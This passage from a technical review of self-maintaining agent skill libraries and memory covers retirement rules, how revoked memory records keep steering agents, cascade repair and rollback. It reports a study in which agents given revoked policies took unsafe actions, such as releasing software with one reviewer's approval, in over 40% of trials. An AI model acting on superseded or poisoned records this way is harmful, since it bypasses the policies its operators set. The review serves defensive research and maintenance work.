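for some t > 0 on the same kind of tasks. In their account, the system first adds skills without checking whether they help. Near-duplicates and stale skills then crowd useful ones out of the search results. Finally, a misleading skill makes the model fail more often, and this looks as though the tasks were simply hard.

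Their remedy is Ratchet, the self-maintaining skill library described earlier. In each round, it attempts every task with one skill or none. The same model, prompted as a critic, labels the failures, and three failures with the same label can trigger a new skill. Each skill has a contribution score,

ĉ = (successes − failures) / trials,

where a trial is one attempt at a task with that skill loaded. Ratchet retires a skill once it has at least 100 trials and a score of −0.10 or lower. It also caps the active set at 50. When a new skill would exceed the cap, the one with the lowest score has to leave.

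The test used MBPP+, a set of short Python problems. Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 without skills five times on each of 378 problems, dropped about 273 that it solved every time, and sampled 100 of the rest. Ratchet learned from 60 of these, and the researchers measured its pass rate on the other 40. The model had one call per problem and couldn't run its code. Over 100 rounds, the average pass rate rose from 25.8% to 58.4%.

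The researchers then changed one part of the system at a time and ran each setting three times. The gain in the table is the average pass rate over the last ten rounds minus the average over the first ten.

| Setting | Gain (points) | Test tasks given a skill | Active skills at end | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +32.8 | 73% | 50 | 89 |
| Skills written but never loaded | +0.2 | 0% | 42 | 15 |
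| Closest search match always loaded | +7.7 | 98% | 42 | 69 |
| No guide for writing skills | +18.7 | 80% | 50 | 84 |
| Harsh retirement | −1.9 | 19% | 2 | 51 |
| No merging of similar failure labels | +37.4 | 80% | 50 | 76 |
| No check for failures already covered | +36.3 | 70% | 50 | 94 |
| Cap of 100 | +31.7 | 75% | 100 | 55 |
| Writing guide revised every ten rounds | +37.2 | 74% | 50 | 131 |

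The gain clearly came both from loading the skills and from the freedom to load none. The writing guide, a fixed document that lists what each skill must contain and avoid, added 14 points. The duplicate filters did not help, perhaps because the guide already kept the skills consistent. Doubling the cap hardly changed the average gain, but results varied more, with the three runs gaining between 17 and 44 points, compared with 30 to 34 under the standard cap.

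Harsh retirement lowered the evidence floor from 100 trials to 20 and retired any skill with a score of zero or lower. By round 30 only two skills were left. The pass rate ended 1.9 points below where it began, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that poor maintenance can be worse than having no skills. The evidence of harm is weak, because a loss of 1.9 points is less than one task in 40 and is measured against each run's own first ten rounds, not against a parallel run without skills. However, all three runs declined, and harsh retirement certainly eliminated the 33-point gain.

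The experiment shows that a maintained library can improve a great deal and that excessive retirement can undo the improvement. But every setting in the table uses both retirement and a cap, so the experiment doesn't show an unmaintained library getting worse, which is the decline Zhang and colleagues set out to explain.

The longer Ratchet paper, also by Zhang and colleagues, adds a test on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. An agent that could run tests and revise its work improved from 65% to a peak of 87% within 20 rounds. The peak exaggerates the improvement because it is the score from the luckiest round. On the Python problems, even runs that never loaded a skill peaked 9 points above their starting level.

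### What the contribution score leaves out

If p is the pass rate with a skill loaded, the contribution score equals 2p − 1. A score of −0.10 therefore means a pass rate of 45%, regardless of how often the model would pass without the skill.

Suppose a skill raises the pass rate on hard tasks from 26% to 44%. After 100 trials it has 44 successes and 56 failures, so its score is −0.12 and Ratchet retires it. Another skill lowers the pass rate on easy tasks from 90% to 60%, but its score is +0.20, so Ratchet keeps it. The score mostly reflects how difficult the tasks are. It measures harm only when the model would pass about half of the tasks without the skill.

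The longer paper instead defines a skill's contribution as its effect, the average pass rate with the skill minus the average without it. By this definition, the skill for hard tasks contributes +0.18 and the one for easy tasks −0.30. But Ratchet's score leaves out the pass rate without the skill. Zhang and colleagues do list as a limitation that retirement measures correlation, not causation.

The missing comparison also suggests a simpler explanation for the harsh setting's results. Zhang and colleagues attribute them to bad luck, because 20 trials are too few to judge a skill. However, the harsh setting retired skills that scored zero or lower, which means a pass rate of 50% or lower, and the model passed only about 30% of these tasks at the start. A skill that raised the rate from 30% to 45% would have a 75% chance of retirement at its twentieth trial. Even with average luck, it would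 fall below the threshold. The harsh setting changed both the threshold and the evidence floor, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The standard setting may have avoided the same outcome partly because its retirement rule acted so rarely. The longer paper's counts imply about 7,200 trials in a standard run, enough for at most 72 skills to reach 100 trials each. Since 89 skills were retired, at least 17 must have left in some other way, most likely because of the cap. The cap only ranks skills against each other, so a badly set threshold doesn't affect it. But Zhang and colleagues describe no minimum number of trials before the cap can remove a skill, so a promising new skill could be removed after a few unlucky trials.

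### How much 100 trials can show

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of n independent results is likely to be from the true value. If the results lie within a range of width R, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error is no larger than

ε = R √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

The longer Ratchet paper sets the failure probability δ at 0.001 and gives an error of 0.44 for 20 trials and 0.20 for 100. These figures assume R = 1, which is right for a pass rate between 0 and 1. The contribution score ranges from −1 to 1, so R is 2 and the errors double.

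| Trials | Error in the paper (δ = 0.001) | Error for a score from −1 to 1 (δ = 0.001) | The same with δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

Hoeffding's inequality gives a worst-case bound, so the real uncertainty is usually smaller. Still, 20 trials provide very little information about a skill's effect, and even 100 can reveal only a large one.

Zhang and colleagues use this error in what they call a non-divergence guarantee. If τ is the retirement threshold of 0.10 and C is the cap of 50 skills, the expected pass rate can't fall below the no-skill level by more than

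τ + ε + Cδ = 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.35.

On the Python problems, the no-skill level was about 0.26, so the guaranteed minimum is below zero and rules out no possible result. With the corrected error, the margin grows to 0.54. An agent that passes 65% of its tasks without skills could drop to 11% without violating the bound. The researchers acknowledge that the bound is loose, but argue that systems without a cap have no finite bound. This is a weak advantage, since no pass rate can fall below zero.

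The proof also makes two assumptions that Ratchet doesn't meet. It treats the contribution score as an unbiased estimate of the difference from the no-skill level, and it assumes that every active skill has had its 100 trials. With 50 active skills sharing about 72 trials a round, an average skill would need about 70 rounds to reach 100, and until then the proof doesn't limit the harm that skill can do.

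The rule Ratchet actually applies offers some protection. A skill survives its check at 100 trials only if its measured pass rate is above 45%. If that measurement is off by up to 20 percentage points, the skill's true pass rate is probably at least 25%, which is roughly what the model achieved without skills on the same problems.

Requiring more trials before a skill can be retired reduces the chance of removing a good one because of unlucky results, but it also keeps harmful ones in use for longer. A minimum of 100 trials may be a reasonable compromise in an experiment with thousands of attempts, but a memory entry that an agent uses twice a week would take almost a year to reach it.

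### SkillForge's separate thresholds

Some systems train the model while the skill library grows, which makes the value of a skill change faster. *SKILLFORGE* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model of 7 billion weights. It rates each skill by its fitness, which is the success rate of the attempts for which the system retrieved that skill. A skill begins on trial and becomes active after enough uses. It becomes stable when it has enough uses and its fitness reaches 0.7.

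SkillForge returns a stable skill to active when its fitness falls below a demotion threshold somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7. The gap between that threshold and 0.7 prevents a skill from switching back and forth when its fitness fluctuates around 0.7. SkillForge retires an active skill when its fitness falls below 0.4, again only after a minimum number of uses. When the library is full, it removes only active skills.

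However, SkillForge carries out demotions before retirements in each maintenance cycle, so it can demote and retire a stable skill in the same cycle if the skill's fitness has dropped below 0.4. To guarantee the skill extra time, a maintainer would have to require that its fitness stay low into the next cycle before retirement.

Past success turned out to be a poor reason to exempt a skill from retirement. Ge and colleagues recorded 318 retirements, and 57% were of skills that had once been stable. They use the term "delayed obsolescence" for cases where the model improves and instructions that once helped it begin to hinder it.

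SkillForge is slow to detect such a change because fitness is an average over all of a skill's uses. If a skill succeeds in 70 of its first 100 uses and then in only one in five, it takes another 150 uses for its fitness to fall to 0.4. An average that gives recent results more weight would react sooner but cause more false alarms.

Fitness also lacks a comparison with attempts made without the skill. Ge and colleagues used the same thresholds for household tasks, where the trained agent succeeded 92% of the time, and for questions that require a search, where it succeeded 49%. A skill could therefore lower success on the household tasks to 50% without being retired. As a check, they estimated the effect of leaving out one skill at a time, and the estimates agreed with 93% of the retirement decisions. This is good evidence for the decisions they examined, though agreement might be lower in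 a library with more variation in difficulty.

Unlike the Ratchet experiment, this one included a setting without retirement or a size limit. In that setting, the library for household tasks grew to 132 skills instead of 100, and success was 1.0 point lower on household tasks, 2.5 on online shopping and 0.8 on search questions. Each setting had only one training run, so differences this small could be due to chance. Skipping the filter that removed weak skills before training lowered success somewhat more, by 1.7, 3.5 and 1.2 points respectively.

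### SELM's list of retired names

SELM has a validation gate that tests a changed library before accepting it, and a separate rule for retiring skills. It keeps two numbers for each skill, utility and confidence. Utility is a moving average of results, and each update combines 60% of the old value with 40% of the latest average. Confidence rises or falls by one when the model that maintains the library votes for or against the skill. SELM retires a skill when its utility falls below 0.05 or its confidence gets too low. The description and the published algorithm differ on whether a confidence of exactly zero is low enough, so anyone who reuses the method has to settle this and record the choice.

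A utility of 0.05 means that almost every recent task with the skill failed. In the one run that Hu and colleagues describe in detail, low confidence caused all three retirements. The maintaining model's votes therefore decided them, although the model had seen the results when it voted.

The utility rule doesn't require a minimum number of uses before a skill can be retired. If a skill starts at 0.5, each update contains one task, and tasks are scored only as pass or fail, five failures in a row lower its utility to 0.04. On tasks that the model passes 26% of the time, a skill with no effect has a 22% chance of starting with five failures. SELM's partial credit and larger batches make this less likely, but requiring a minimum number of uses would be a simple safeguard.

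Retired skills go to a list called the graveyard, which holds up to 50 of them, and SELM rejects any new skill whose name is on the list. Without such a list, a model given the same failures may write the same bad skill again. When Hu and colleagues removed the graveyard, accuracy on the spreadsheet benchmark fell by 6.1 points, in a test that again used only one model.

The block compares only exact names, so it is easy to bypass by accident. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that an equivalent skill can enter under another name. The block also prevents a sound skill that was retired by mistake from returning under its own name, even if later evidence favors it. A more useful list would include each retired skill's text, why it was retired and the tasks it failed. A similar candidate could then enter if it passed those tasks, whatever its name.

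### Telling harmful skills from absorbed ones

A skill that adds nothing may be useless, or the model may have learned to do without it. A score based on successful uses can't distinguish these cases, and it will be high if the model has learned to do without the skill. Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2026) distinguish them with a randomized experiment during training in *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*.

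The TrackRL system makes eight attempts at each training task. For each attempt, it randomly supplies or withholds each skill it has selected, independently of the other skills. For each skill, it then subtracts the success rate without the skill from the success rate with it. All eight attempts use the same task and the same version of the model, so the task's difficulty doesn't distort the comparison. The independent choices also prevent a useless skill from getting credit, over many tasks, for a good one that the system often selects with it.

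TrackRL calculates a skill's utility by averaging these differences over many tasks, giving more weight to recent and better balanced comparisons. It also calculates the skill's mastery, which is the success rate when the system selected the skill but withheld it.

| Evidence after at least 10 comparisons | What TrackRL does |
|---|---|
| Utility is more than two standard errors below zero | Removes the skill as harmful and rejects later candidates that closely resemble it |
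| Utility is zero or lower, and mastery is reliably above 50% and above the usual rate for that type of task | Retires the skill as absorbed |
| Utility is zero or lower, and the library is over its limit | Removes the skill, starting with the lowest utility |
| Anything else | Keeps the skill |

The rule for absorbed skills covers only those that guide a whole task. If the model completes a task without a skill that guides a single step, that step may not have mattered, or the model may have made up for it later.

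Zhu and colleagues trace one skill that TrackRL retired at step 39 of 160, after its utility had remained at zero while its mastery rose from 0.5 to 0.97. TrackRL removed another as harmful at step 91, when its utility was −0.11. A third was still in use at the end, with a utility of 0.07 after 310 comparisons. The library may exceed its limit of 300 skills for each of the two kinds when every remaining skill is either helpful or has had fewer than 10 comparisons, which avoids the problem with Ratchet's cap.

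On a benchmark of household tasks, the agent succeeded in 78.1% of 128 games. Success fell to 61.7% when TrackRL supplied or withheld all the selected skills together, so that it could evaluate them only as a group. When TrackRL evaluated skills separately but never removed any, success was 71.9%, though a difference of 6 points on 128 games could easily be chance. Retiring skills had a much larger effect when the researchers took all skills away after training. The model then succeeded in 72.7% of games if TrackRL had retired skills during training and in 53.1% if it had not. The researchers suggest that a model that always has its skills available comes to rely on them.

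This and the small differences in SkillForge make the case for retirement weaker than discussions of library drift imply, at least for an agent that keeps its library. Careless retirement lowered Ratchet's score by 33 points, while going without retirement lowered the scores of the two systems that tried it by between 1 and 6 points. When the evidence about a skill is unclear, keeping it is usually safer than retiring it, unless it can cause damage that an average score doesn't capture.

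TrackRL's treatment of harmful skills is stricter than its evidence supports. If a skill has no real effect, its measured effect will still fall more than two standard errors below zero in roughly 2% of checks, and the system checks at every training step. Over a long run, it will probably exclude some harmless skills permanently. Because it also rejects close copies, it may reject a corrected version that differs from the harmful one by a single word. By contrast, the system can relearn an absorbed skill if the model forgets it.

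A frozen model can't absorb a skill, but a newer model that replaces it may not need the skill. A maintainer who sometimes withholds the skill would then see the success rate without it rise after the upgrade, and could retire it. The retired copy is worth keeping in case the company later moves to a cheaper model.

### Comparisons in a product

Withholding skills does little harm in training because the system makes eight attempts anyway. In a product, a user whose agent doesn't receive a helpful skill gets a worse result. Withholding the skill in a tenth of cases instead of half would affect fewer users, but the maintainer would then need about 2.8 times as many cases for the same precision.

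Detecting a harmful component takes a lot of data, even when cases are split evenly between runs with and without it. If the agent succeeds about half the time, it takes some 1,600 cases to reduce the standard error of the difference in success rates to 2.5 percentage points, which makes a 5-point loss just detectable. Widely shared skills may be used in that many cases, but most memory entries in a single user's store never will be.

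The maintainer can test a rarely used component by rerunning stored tasks with and without it, as when it was admitted. This gives paired comparisons without affecting users, but it only shows how the component performs on those tasks. The maintainer can also test components of the same kind as a group, such as all the entries that one process wrote, and retire or repair the process if the group does harm. If there is still little evidence, a low score should prompt a review rather than automatic retirement. A rule that forbids dangerous actions needs this review even when there is plenty of evidence, because blocking those actions may lower the score.

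## Withdrawing a component and what was derived from it

Retiring a harmful component stops the agent from loading it but may not end its influence. The agent may already have used the component to produce summaries, other skills and stored results, and these remain in use.

### Marking, removing, deleting and withdrawing

A maintainer can mark a component as retired, remove it from the active set, delete the stored copy, or end its influence on the agent's behavior. Doing one of these doesn't guarantee the others.

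Marking a component as deprecated can differ from removing it, as the open-source coding agent yoyo shows. According to yologdev's *yoyo*, the project's description page, the agent grew from 200 lines of code to more than 100,000 in 107 days by rewriting itself. It also maintains its own skills, following a set of instructions called *skill-evolve*. Each skill file has a status field, which the agent sets to `deprecated` when the skill scores below 0.3 or has gone unused for 10 sessions.

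The loader ignores this field and loads every valid skill in the skills folder. The instructions acknowledge this and call the field "bookkeeping". To unload a skill, the agent has to move it to a separate folder, `skills_attic`, which it is supposed to do after five more idle sessions. At about three sessions a day, a deprecated skill stays loaded for nearly two more days. It can stay loaded longer, because skill maintenance runs only about once every five sessions and makes at most one change each time.

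The model doesn't see which skills are marked as deprecated when it chooses one. According to yoagent's *Skills*, the loader's documentation, the prompt lists only each skill's name, description and location. The agent adds a warning to the description of a new, unreviewed skill, but not to that of a deprecated one. If the agent uses a deprecated skill, the skill's status returns to active.

A loader avoids this problem if it skips marked components. One software package documented on pkg.go.dev disables a skill by putting a marker file in the skill's folder, and its loader skips any folder that contains one.

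| Act | What it involves in yoyo | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Marking as retired | Setting the status to `deprecated` | The skill is still in every prompt |
| Removing from the active set | Moving the folder to `skills_attic` and restarting | The agent could still open the file |
| Deleting the copy | Destroying the folder and its earlier versions in the project's history | Lessons and code that the agent wrote using the skill |
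| Ending the influence | Finding those lessons and that code, then removing or correcting them | Effects outside the system, such as replies already sent to users |

The restart is necessary because yoagent reads the skills folder only at startup. Lessons can remain after a skill is deleted because yoyo stores them separately and includes a summary of them in every prompt.

### Revoked facts that agents still follow

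Many memory systems mark an outdated fact as invalid but keep it, so that an auditor can later see what the agent had stored. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether the mark prevents agents from acting on the fact, using five systems: Graphiti, Zep (which shares Graphiti's engine), mem0, langmem and cognee.

In each system, the researchers stored an old policy that allowed a harmful action, such as releasing software with only one reviewer's approval, and a new policy that prohibited it. They then asked the system an ordinary question, gave the returned records to an agent, and had the agent choose between a safe and an unsafe action. They ran each of nine scenarios ten times with each of nine models. In one version of the test, they wrote the records in the system's own format and marked the old policy as revoked where the system allowed it. In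 the other, they supplied plain text about the change, and the system had to infer that the old policy no longer applied.

Revocation failed in three ways:

- The system didn't record it. Given plain text, cognee, langmem and mem0 kept both policies and marked neither as revoked in any of the nine scenarios.
- The system recorded it but hid the mark. Zep marked the old policy in six scenarios, but it never passes the mark to the application, which therefore can't filter by it.
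- The system exposed the mark but didn't enforce it. Graphiti returns revoked facts by default. With marked records, mem0 does so only if someone switches off its filter, as the researchers did in one setting.

When the old policy carried a mark, Graphiti and unfiltered mem0 still returned it every time and ranked it above its replacement. Agents took the unsafe action in 44.2% of trials with Graphiti and 42.1% with mem0. When a filter excluded revoked records, agents took the unsafe action in none of 1,620 trials.

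The agents received only the text of the records, so they couldn't tell which policy was current. An instruction to ignore superseded facts therefore helped little, lowering the combined rate from 43.1% to 37.2%. The rate ranged from 0% to 94% across scenarios, so the average is a poor guide to how often this would happen in a real product.

Shen and colleagues then built a guard, a program that checks validity every time the agent reads from memory. It first withholds any record marked as revoked. Among the rest, it looks for pairs that cover the same subject but contain opposite words, different numbers or a negation in only one record. It withholds the older record in each pair. If it can't determine which is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict. An earlier version instead guessed which was older from the order of the search results. On a system that supplied no dates or marks,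 that version withheld the current policy and raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%.

The guard is reliable when it can read the marks. In the test with marked records, it withheld all 30 revoked records that Graphiti and the unfiltered mem0 returned. Zep hides the marks, and there the guard withheld only 4 of 14 revoked records and lowered the rate of unsafe actions from 44.9% to 38.9%. When the researchers had supplied the policies as plain text, the guard also wrongly withheld 22 of 132 current records across all the systems.

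Even a filter that blocks every revoked record misses the new records an agent writes after acting on a revoked one. In a further experiment on Graphiti, the researchers took the decisions of agents that had chosen the unsafe action and stored them as new records. Another agent then worked on a related task with the filter on. It chose the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs, although the same filter had previously prevented every unsafe action. When Graphiti's own software selected which decisions to store, it kept 12% of them, and the agent chose the unsafe action in 7.5% of runs. The risk therefore depends heavily on how much of its own work an agent saves.

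### The cascade problem

A descendant is an item that the agent made using an earlier one, such as a stored decision. Descendants can have descendants of their own. For example, an agent that handles refunds might misread a message and store a false record that refunds up to $5,000 need no approval, when the real limit is $500. The table shows what happens to six items in the agent's memory when someone deletes or corrects that record.

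| Item | Made from | After deletion | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| False record about the $5,000 limit | Misread message | Gone | Replaced by the $500 limit |
| True record that customers have 30 days to return goods | Company website | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Summary of refund policy | Both records above | Rebuild without a limit | Rebuild from both |
| Refund skill | Summary | Rebuild only if it can work without a limit | Rewrite from the new summary |
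| Cached list of refunds cleared for payment | Refund skill | Withdraw unless the skill can be rebuilt | Recompute |
| True record that staff discounts up to $50 need no approval | Manager's email | Unaffected | Unaffected |

If the maintainer fixes only the false record, the summary, the skill and the cached list will still reflect the $5,000 limit. Searching for similar text is a poor way to find them because it would probably return the correct record about staff discounts and miss the cached list, which contains only names and amounts. *PACMI* (2026) makes the same distinction between similarity and derivation in an example about hotel bookings, and it traces recorded dependencies instead. Correcting the memory does not recover refunds that the agent has already paid.

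### How MemoRepair repairs a cascade

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps a graph of stored items, in which a link from one item to another means that the agent used the first to produce the second. When someone deletes or corrects an item, or an outside tool changes, the system follows the links forward and collects every item it can reach. In the refund example, it would find the false record, the summary, the skill and the cached list.

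The system takes all of these out of service before repairing any of them. In a test, skipping this step cut the repair time by about half, but the agent could use every stale item in the meantime.

It then chooses a repair method for each descendant. It recomputes results that a program can reproduce exactly, and regenerates summaries and text skills if enough valid evidence remains. It trains adapters further to suppress what they learned from the invalid data. All other descendants stay out of service.

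Some repairs cost more than they are worth, so the system selects the set with the largest total of

w_i − λc_i,

where w_i is the value of repairing item i, c_i is the cost, and λ sets how much cost matters. It can select an item only if it also selects the repairs that the item depends on. Take λ = 0.3, a summary with value 1 and cost 5, and a skill with value 2 and cost 3. The summary scores −0.5, so it isn't worth repairing for its own sake. But the skill scores +1.1 and needs the summary, so the system repairs both for a total of +0.6.

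The system makes the selected repairs in order of dependency and tests each result. An item that passes returns to service, and one that fails stays out, along with everything that depends on it. These tests have to be thorough, because checking only an item's format wrongly passed 88.6% of cases, and checking only its task performance wrongly passed 29.8%. *MemShift* (2026) points out that ordinary software tools benefit from this kind of updating because their rebuilds are deterministic. But a language model may write a different skill each time.

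Zhao and colleagues tested MemoRepair on records of agents' work from two benchmarks, ToolBench for tool use and MemoryArena for long-term memory. After a source changed, six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items in service, while MemoRepair left none. The zero follows from the design, because the researchers supplied a complete graph and the system withdraws everything it can trace. The experiment is more informative about how many items return to service and how much work this takes.

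| Benchmark and event | Returned by MemoRepair | Returned when every repair is attempted | MemoRepair's cost relative to attempting every repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, deletion | 22.4% | 24.6% | 0.61 |
| ToolBench, correction | 45.1% | 48.8% | 0.57 |
| ToolBench, tool change | 36.5% | 38.7% | 0.66 |
| MemoryArena, deletion | 5.1% | 5.5% | 0.62 |
| MemoryArena, correction | 33.1% | 35.6% | 0.76 |
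| MemoryArena, tool change | 17.0% | 18.4% | 0.64 |

MemoRepair recovered more than 90% of what full repair could, at 57% to 76% of the cost. But most descendants never returned, even though these percentages exclude items the system had no way to repair. In MemoryArena, few items returned after deletions because many couldn't be rebuilt without the deleted source.

Withdrawing the cascade without repairing anything also leaves no stale items in service. On the researchers' 100-point task score, MemoRepair did only 0.2 to 1.4 points better than this simpler policy. They calculate the score from how many of the items each task uses are missing or stale, so it doesn't measure whether agents completed their work. Still, the small difference suggests that withdrawal is urgent and rebuilding can often wait.

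Adapters need separate treatment because withdrawing text doesn't change their weights. A test with one adapter measured the share of invalid training data that the adapter no longer reproduced. Withdrawing the affected items raised this share only from 8.7% to 12.5%. Further training alone raised it to 85.7%, but 83.4% of the agent's actions still used invalid information because the stored items remained. Doing both raised the share to 86.4% and stopped the agent from using stale items. Full retraining reached only 91.8% and took about eight times as much computing. If the adapter is in its own file, the maintainer can end its direct effect by unloading it.

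### Marking descendants in MAP-Graph

*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) keeps affected descendants in memory and restricts how the agent may use them. When the agent proposes an action, a program traces the ancestry of the memories that support it. If any ancestor is revoked, private or untrusted, the program blocks the action if it is high-risk. For less risky actions, it may instead require another check or remove some of the information. If someone had marked the refund record as untrusted, the program would stop the agent from paying a large refund based on the refund skill, but an auditor could still read the skill.

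The researchers ran 2,700 synthetic tasks with a small model to compare MAP-Graph with a version that had the same information about each memory but didn't trace ancestry. In tasks where someone had withdrawn permission to use a source, that version wrongly allowed the action 39.3% of the time, while MAP-Graph never did in 450 tasks. Across all tasks, MAP-Graph allowed unsafe actions in 1.5% of cases, compared with 20.8% for the other version. When the researchers switched off MAP-Graph's check before each action, its rate rose to 27.0%. The marks were useful because a program enforced them, whereas yoyo's loader doesn't enforce its status field.

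The benchmark specified which sources were private, revoked or untrusted, but a real system would often lack this information. MAP-Graph also cleared its memory between tasks, so the experiment didn't test cascades that build up over weeks.

### When the record of influence is incomplete

MemoRepair and MAP-Graph both depend on a record of which items the agent derived from which others. To test how complete the record has to be, Zhao and colleagues removed links at random. With 0.5% of the links missing, 8.6% of the affected items stayed in service. This rose to 17.7% with 1% missing and 61.8% with 5% missing.

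The effect is so large because one missing link can hide everything beyond it. If the refund system had no link between the false record and the summary, it would also miss the skill and the cached list. The measured rates are close to what we would expect if finding an affected item depended on about 19 links, each with a 99% chance of being present, since 1 − 0.99^19 is about 17%. A record that is 99% complete is therefore not enough to guarantee that no stale item remains.

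Complete links are hard to obtain. Software can log which items were in the prompt when the model wrote a new one, but not which of them influenced the text. Treating every item in the prompt as a source misses few links but makes cascades very large. In yoyo, which puts its current lessons in every prompt, every new skill would count as a descendant of every current lesson. Asking the model to name its sources gives a smaller graph, but the model may leave some out. Logging the whole prompt is safer because even a few missing links do a lot of damage.

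Summarizing can destroy the record altogether. A maintenance program might condense forty entries into one paragraph and discard the originals. If it doesn't keep a list of them, nobody can tell whether a false entry affected the paragraph. If it keeps only the list, the maintainer can tell that the paragraph is affected but can't rebuild it, and has to withdraw all of it, including what came from the 39 sound entries. Ordinary tests may not reveal the problem, because a summary can lose exact identifiers and dates and still do well on tests of recall, as Ding and colleagues observe.

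Keeping the original entries prevents much of this loss. *Remembering Through Change* (2026) links every derived state to archived observations and proves that valid updates preserve these links, but it doesn't prove that a summary describes its sources correctly. In yoyo, a daily job rebuilds the summary of lessons from an uncompressed archive, so if a maintainer excluded a false lesson, the next day's summary would omit it. Later lessons in the archive may still be based on the false one, and so may skills and code that the agent wrote in the meantime.

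### Withdrawing everything created later

When the links are lost, the maintainer may still have dates. Because an entry can't influence earlier work, withdrawing everything the agent created or edited after the bad entry catches every descendant, provided the dates are correct and cover every place the agent stores its work. Restoring the whole system to an earlier state is a related method, but it also undoes later deletions.

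This fallback removes a lot of sound work. If an agent writes 20 components a day and someone discovers the error after two weeks, the maintainer has to withdraw 280 components, even if only 14 descend from the bad entry and the other 266 are sound. With a graph missing 1% of its links, the maintainer could keep those 266 but, at the rate that Zhao and colleagues measured, would leave two or three of the 14 in service. It is probably worth losing two weeks of notes to remove a false payment limit, but not to remove a wrong formatting preference.

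Zhao and colleagues didn't test this fallback, because even their policy of removing everything withdraws only the recorded cascade. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 683 papers in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* and found little evidence on repairing descendants or on what happens once the agent resumes learning. They point out that one successful example can prove that an attack works, but proof of recovery has to cover every place where the bad influence could return.

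After a serious error, a maintainer can use both dates and links to decide what to withdraw and what to restore. The maintainer first withdraws everything created or edited since the bad entry by any agent that could have read it or its descendants. An item can return quickly if its list of sources is complete and includes neither the bad entry nor any of its descendants. The maintainer then rebuilds the other items from valid evidence and tests them, starting with those the agent uses most. The maintainer should delete the bad entry last, because its identifier is needed to search for its descendants.

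## Rolling back to an earlier state

Tracing everything a bad component influenced takes time, so a maintainer often starts with a rollback, which returns the active set, or one component, to an earlier recorded state. A rollback changes only what the agent loads from then on. If a faulty skill led an agent to email the wrong price to 200 customers this week, restoring last week's skills would prevent more of these emails but wouldn't recall the ones already sent.

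### What rollback can't undo

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's internal state, which software can always return to an earlier point, from the agent's effects on the world, which are only partly reversible. Some actions can be undone exactly. Others can only be compensated for, as when an agent sends a correction after an email or pays a fee to cancel a ticket, and some cannot be remedied.

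*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must have the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. A skill file can often meet all three, but an email fails the third as soon as someone reads it.

Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, tested two ways to reverse a change to an agent's prompt in simulated airline customer service. They either restored a saved copy or had a model write an undo without seeing the old prompt. Two runs of the unchanged agent gave the same outcome on 95% of test tasks. The agent restored from the saved copy also matched the original on 95%, so the restoration was as good as it could be. The model's three attempts at an undo matched the original agent on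 75%, 83% and 90% of a different set of tasks, where two unchanged runs matched on 98%. A maintainer should therefore keep exact copies and not rely on asking the agent to change something back.

While the changed prompts were in use, they altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation. Across three changes, 20 outcomes went from success to failure and 18 from failure to success. The average success rate barely changed, so a maintainer watching only the average would have missed the 20 failures. Restoring the earlier prompt would not have repaired them.

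Few systems offer even internal rollback. Ding and colleagues found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed. They recommend linking every outside effect to the records that justified it, so that a maintainer who finds a bad record can list the payments or messages that need compensation.

### Restoring a snapshot or reversing one change

A snapshot is a copy of all the components at one moment. Restoring it brings back a combination that has already run, but discards everything added since, good or bad. Reversing a single change keeps the later changes but may create a combination that has never run.

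*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a snapshot of an agent's whole memory at every write, and the user can ask for an earlier one in ordinary language. Google's Vertex AI instead keeps a separate history for each memory entry. Snapshots are better for reconstructing what the agent had stored on a certain date, while separate histories are better for correcting one entry.

In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, a later edit changed a different paragraph, and a program then undid the agent's edit. Restoring the whole file also erased the later edit in all four test files. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits affected the same line, the merge made no change and left the conflict for a person. In another test, a command meant to undo the agent's latest commit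 removed a colleague's newer commit instead.

A merge protects text, but it doesn't detect when one component relies on another. Suppose that on Monday an agent edits its `deploy` skill to write each release's version number to a file. On Wednesday it creates an `announce` skill, which reads that file and emails the number to customers. On Friday a maintainer notices that Monday's edit also dropped a safety check, and reverts the whole edit. This fixes `deploy` and causes no text conflict, because `announce` is in its own folder. But `deploy` no longer updates the file, which still contains the number from Thursday's release. After the next release, `announce` emails customers the wrong version number.

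| What the maintainer does on Friday | `deploy` | `announce` | Unrelated work since Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses Monday's edit | Correct | Sends an old number | Kept |
| Restores Sunday's snapshot | Correct | Gone | Lost |
| Reverses Monday's edit and retires `announce` | Correct | Out of use until repaired | Kept |

The last option is usually best, but the maintainer has to know about the dependency. *GraphSkillAA* (2026) describes a system that records links between skills, keeps or rolls back dependent edits together, and retests examples that had used an edited skill.

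Replacing a trained component can break another that was trained later to work with it, even if the replacement does the same job. In *When Skills Fail to Compose*, the researchers trained skills alongside fixed partners, then replaced each partner with a separately trained version of the same operation. Median accuracy on tasks that needed both the skill and its partner fell from 98.0% to 12.7% on one model and from 95.3% to 0.5% on another, although every replacement scored at least 90% alone. They didn't test restoring a partner's older version, but a component trained alongside the newer version could presumably fail in the same way.

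A usable snapshot therefore needs more than the skill files. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes storing the earlier configuration with tool versions, routing settings and any steps needed to convert memory back to its old format. It also recommends testing the recovery procedure before anyone needs it. The proposal is theoretical, but testing recovery on Friday's example would have a good chance of exposing the wrong number before customers received it.

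### How Hermes Agent rolls back skills

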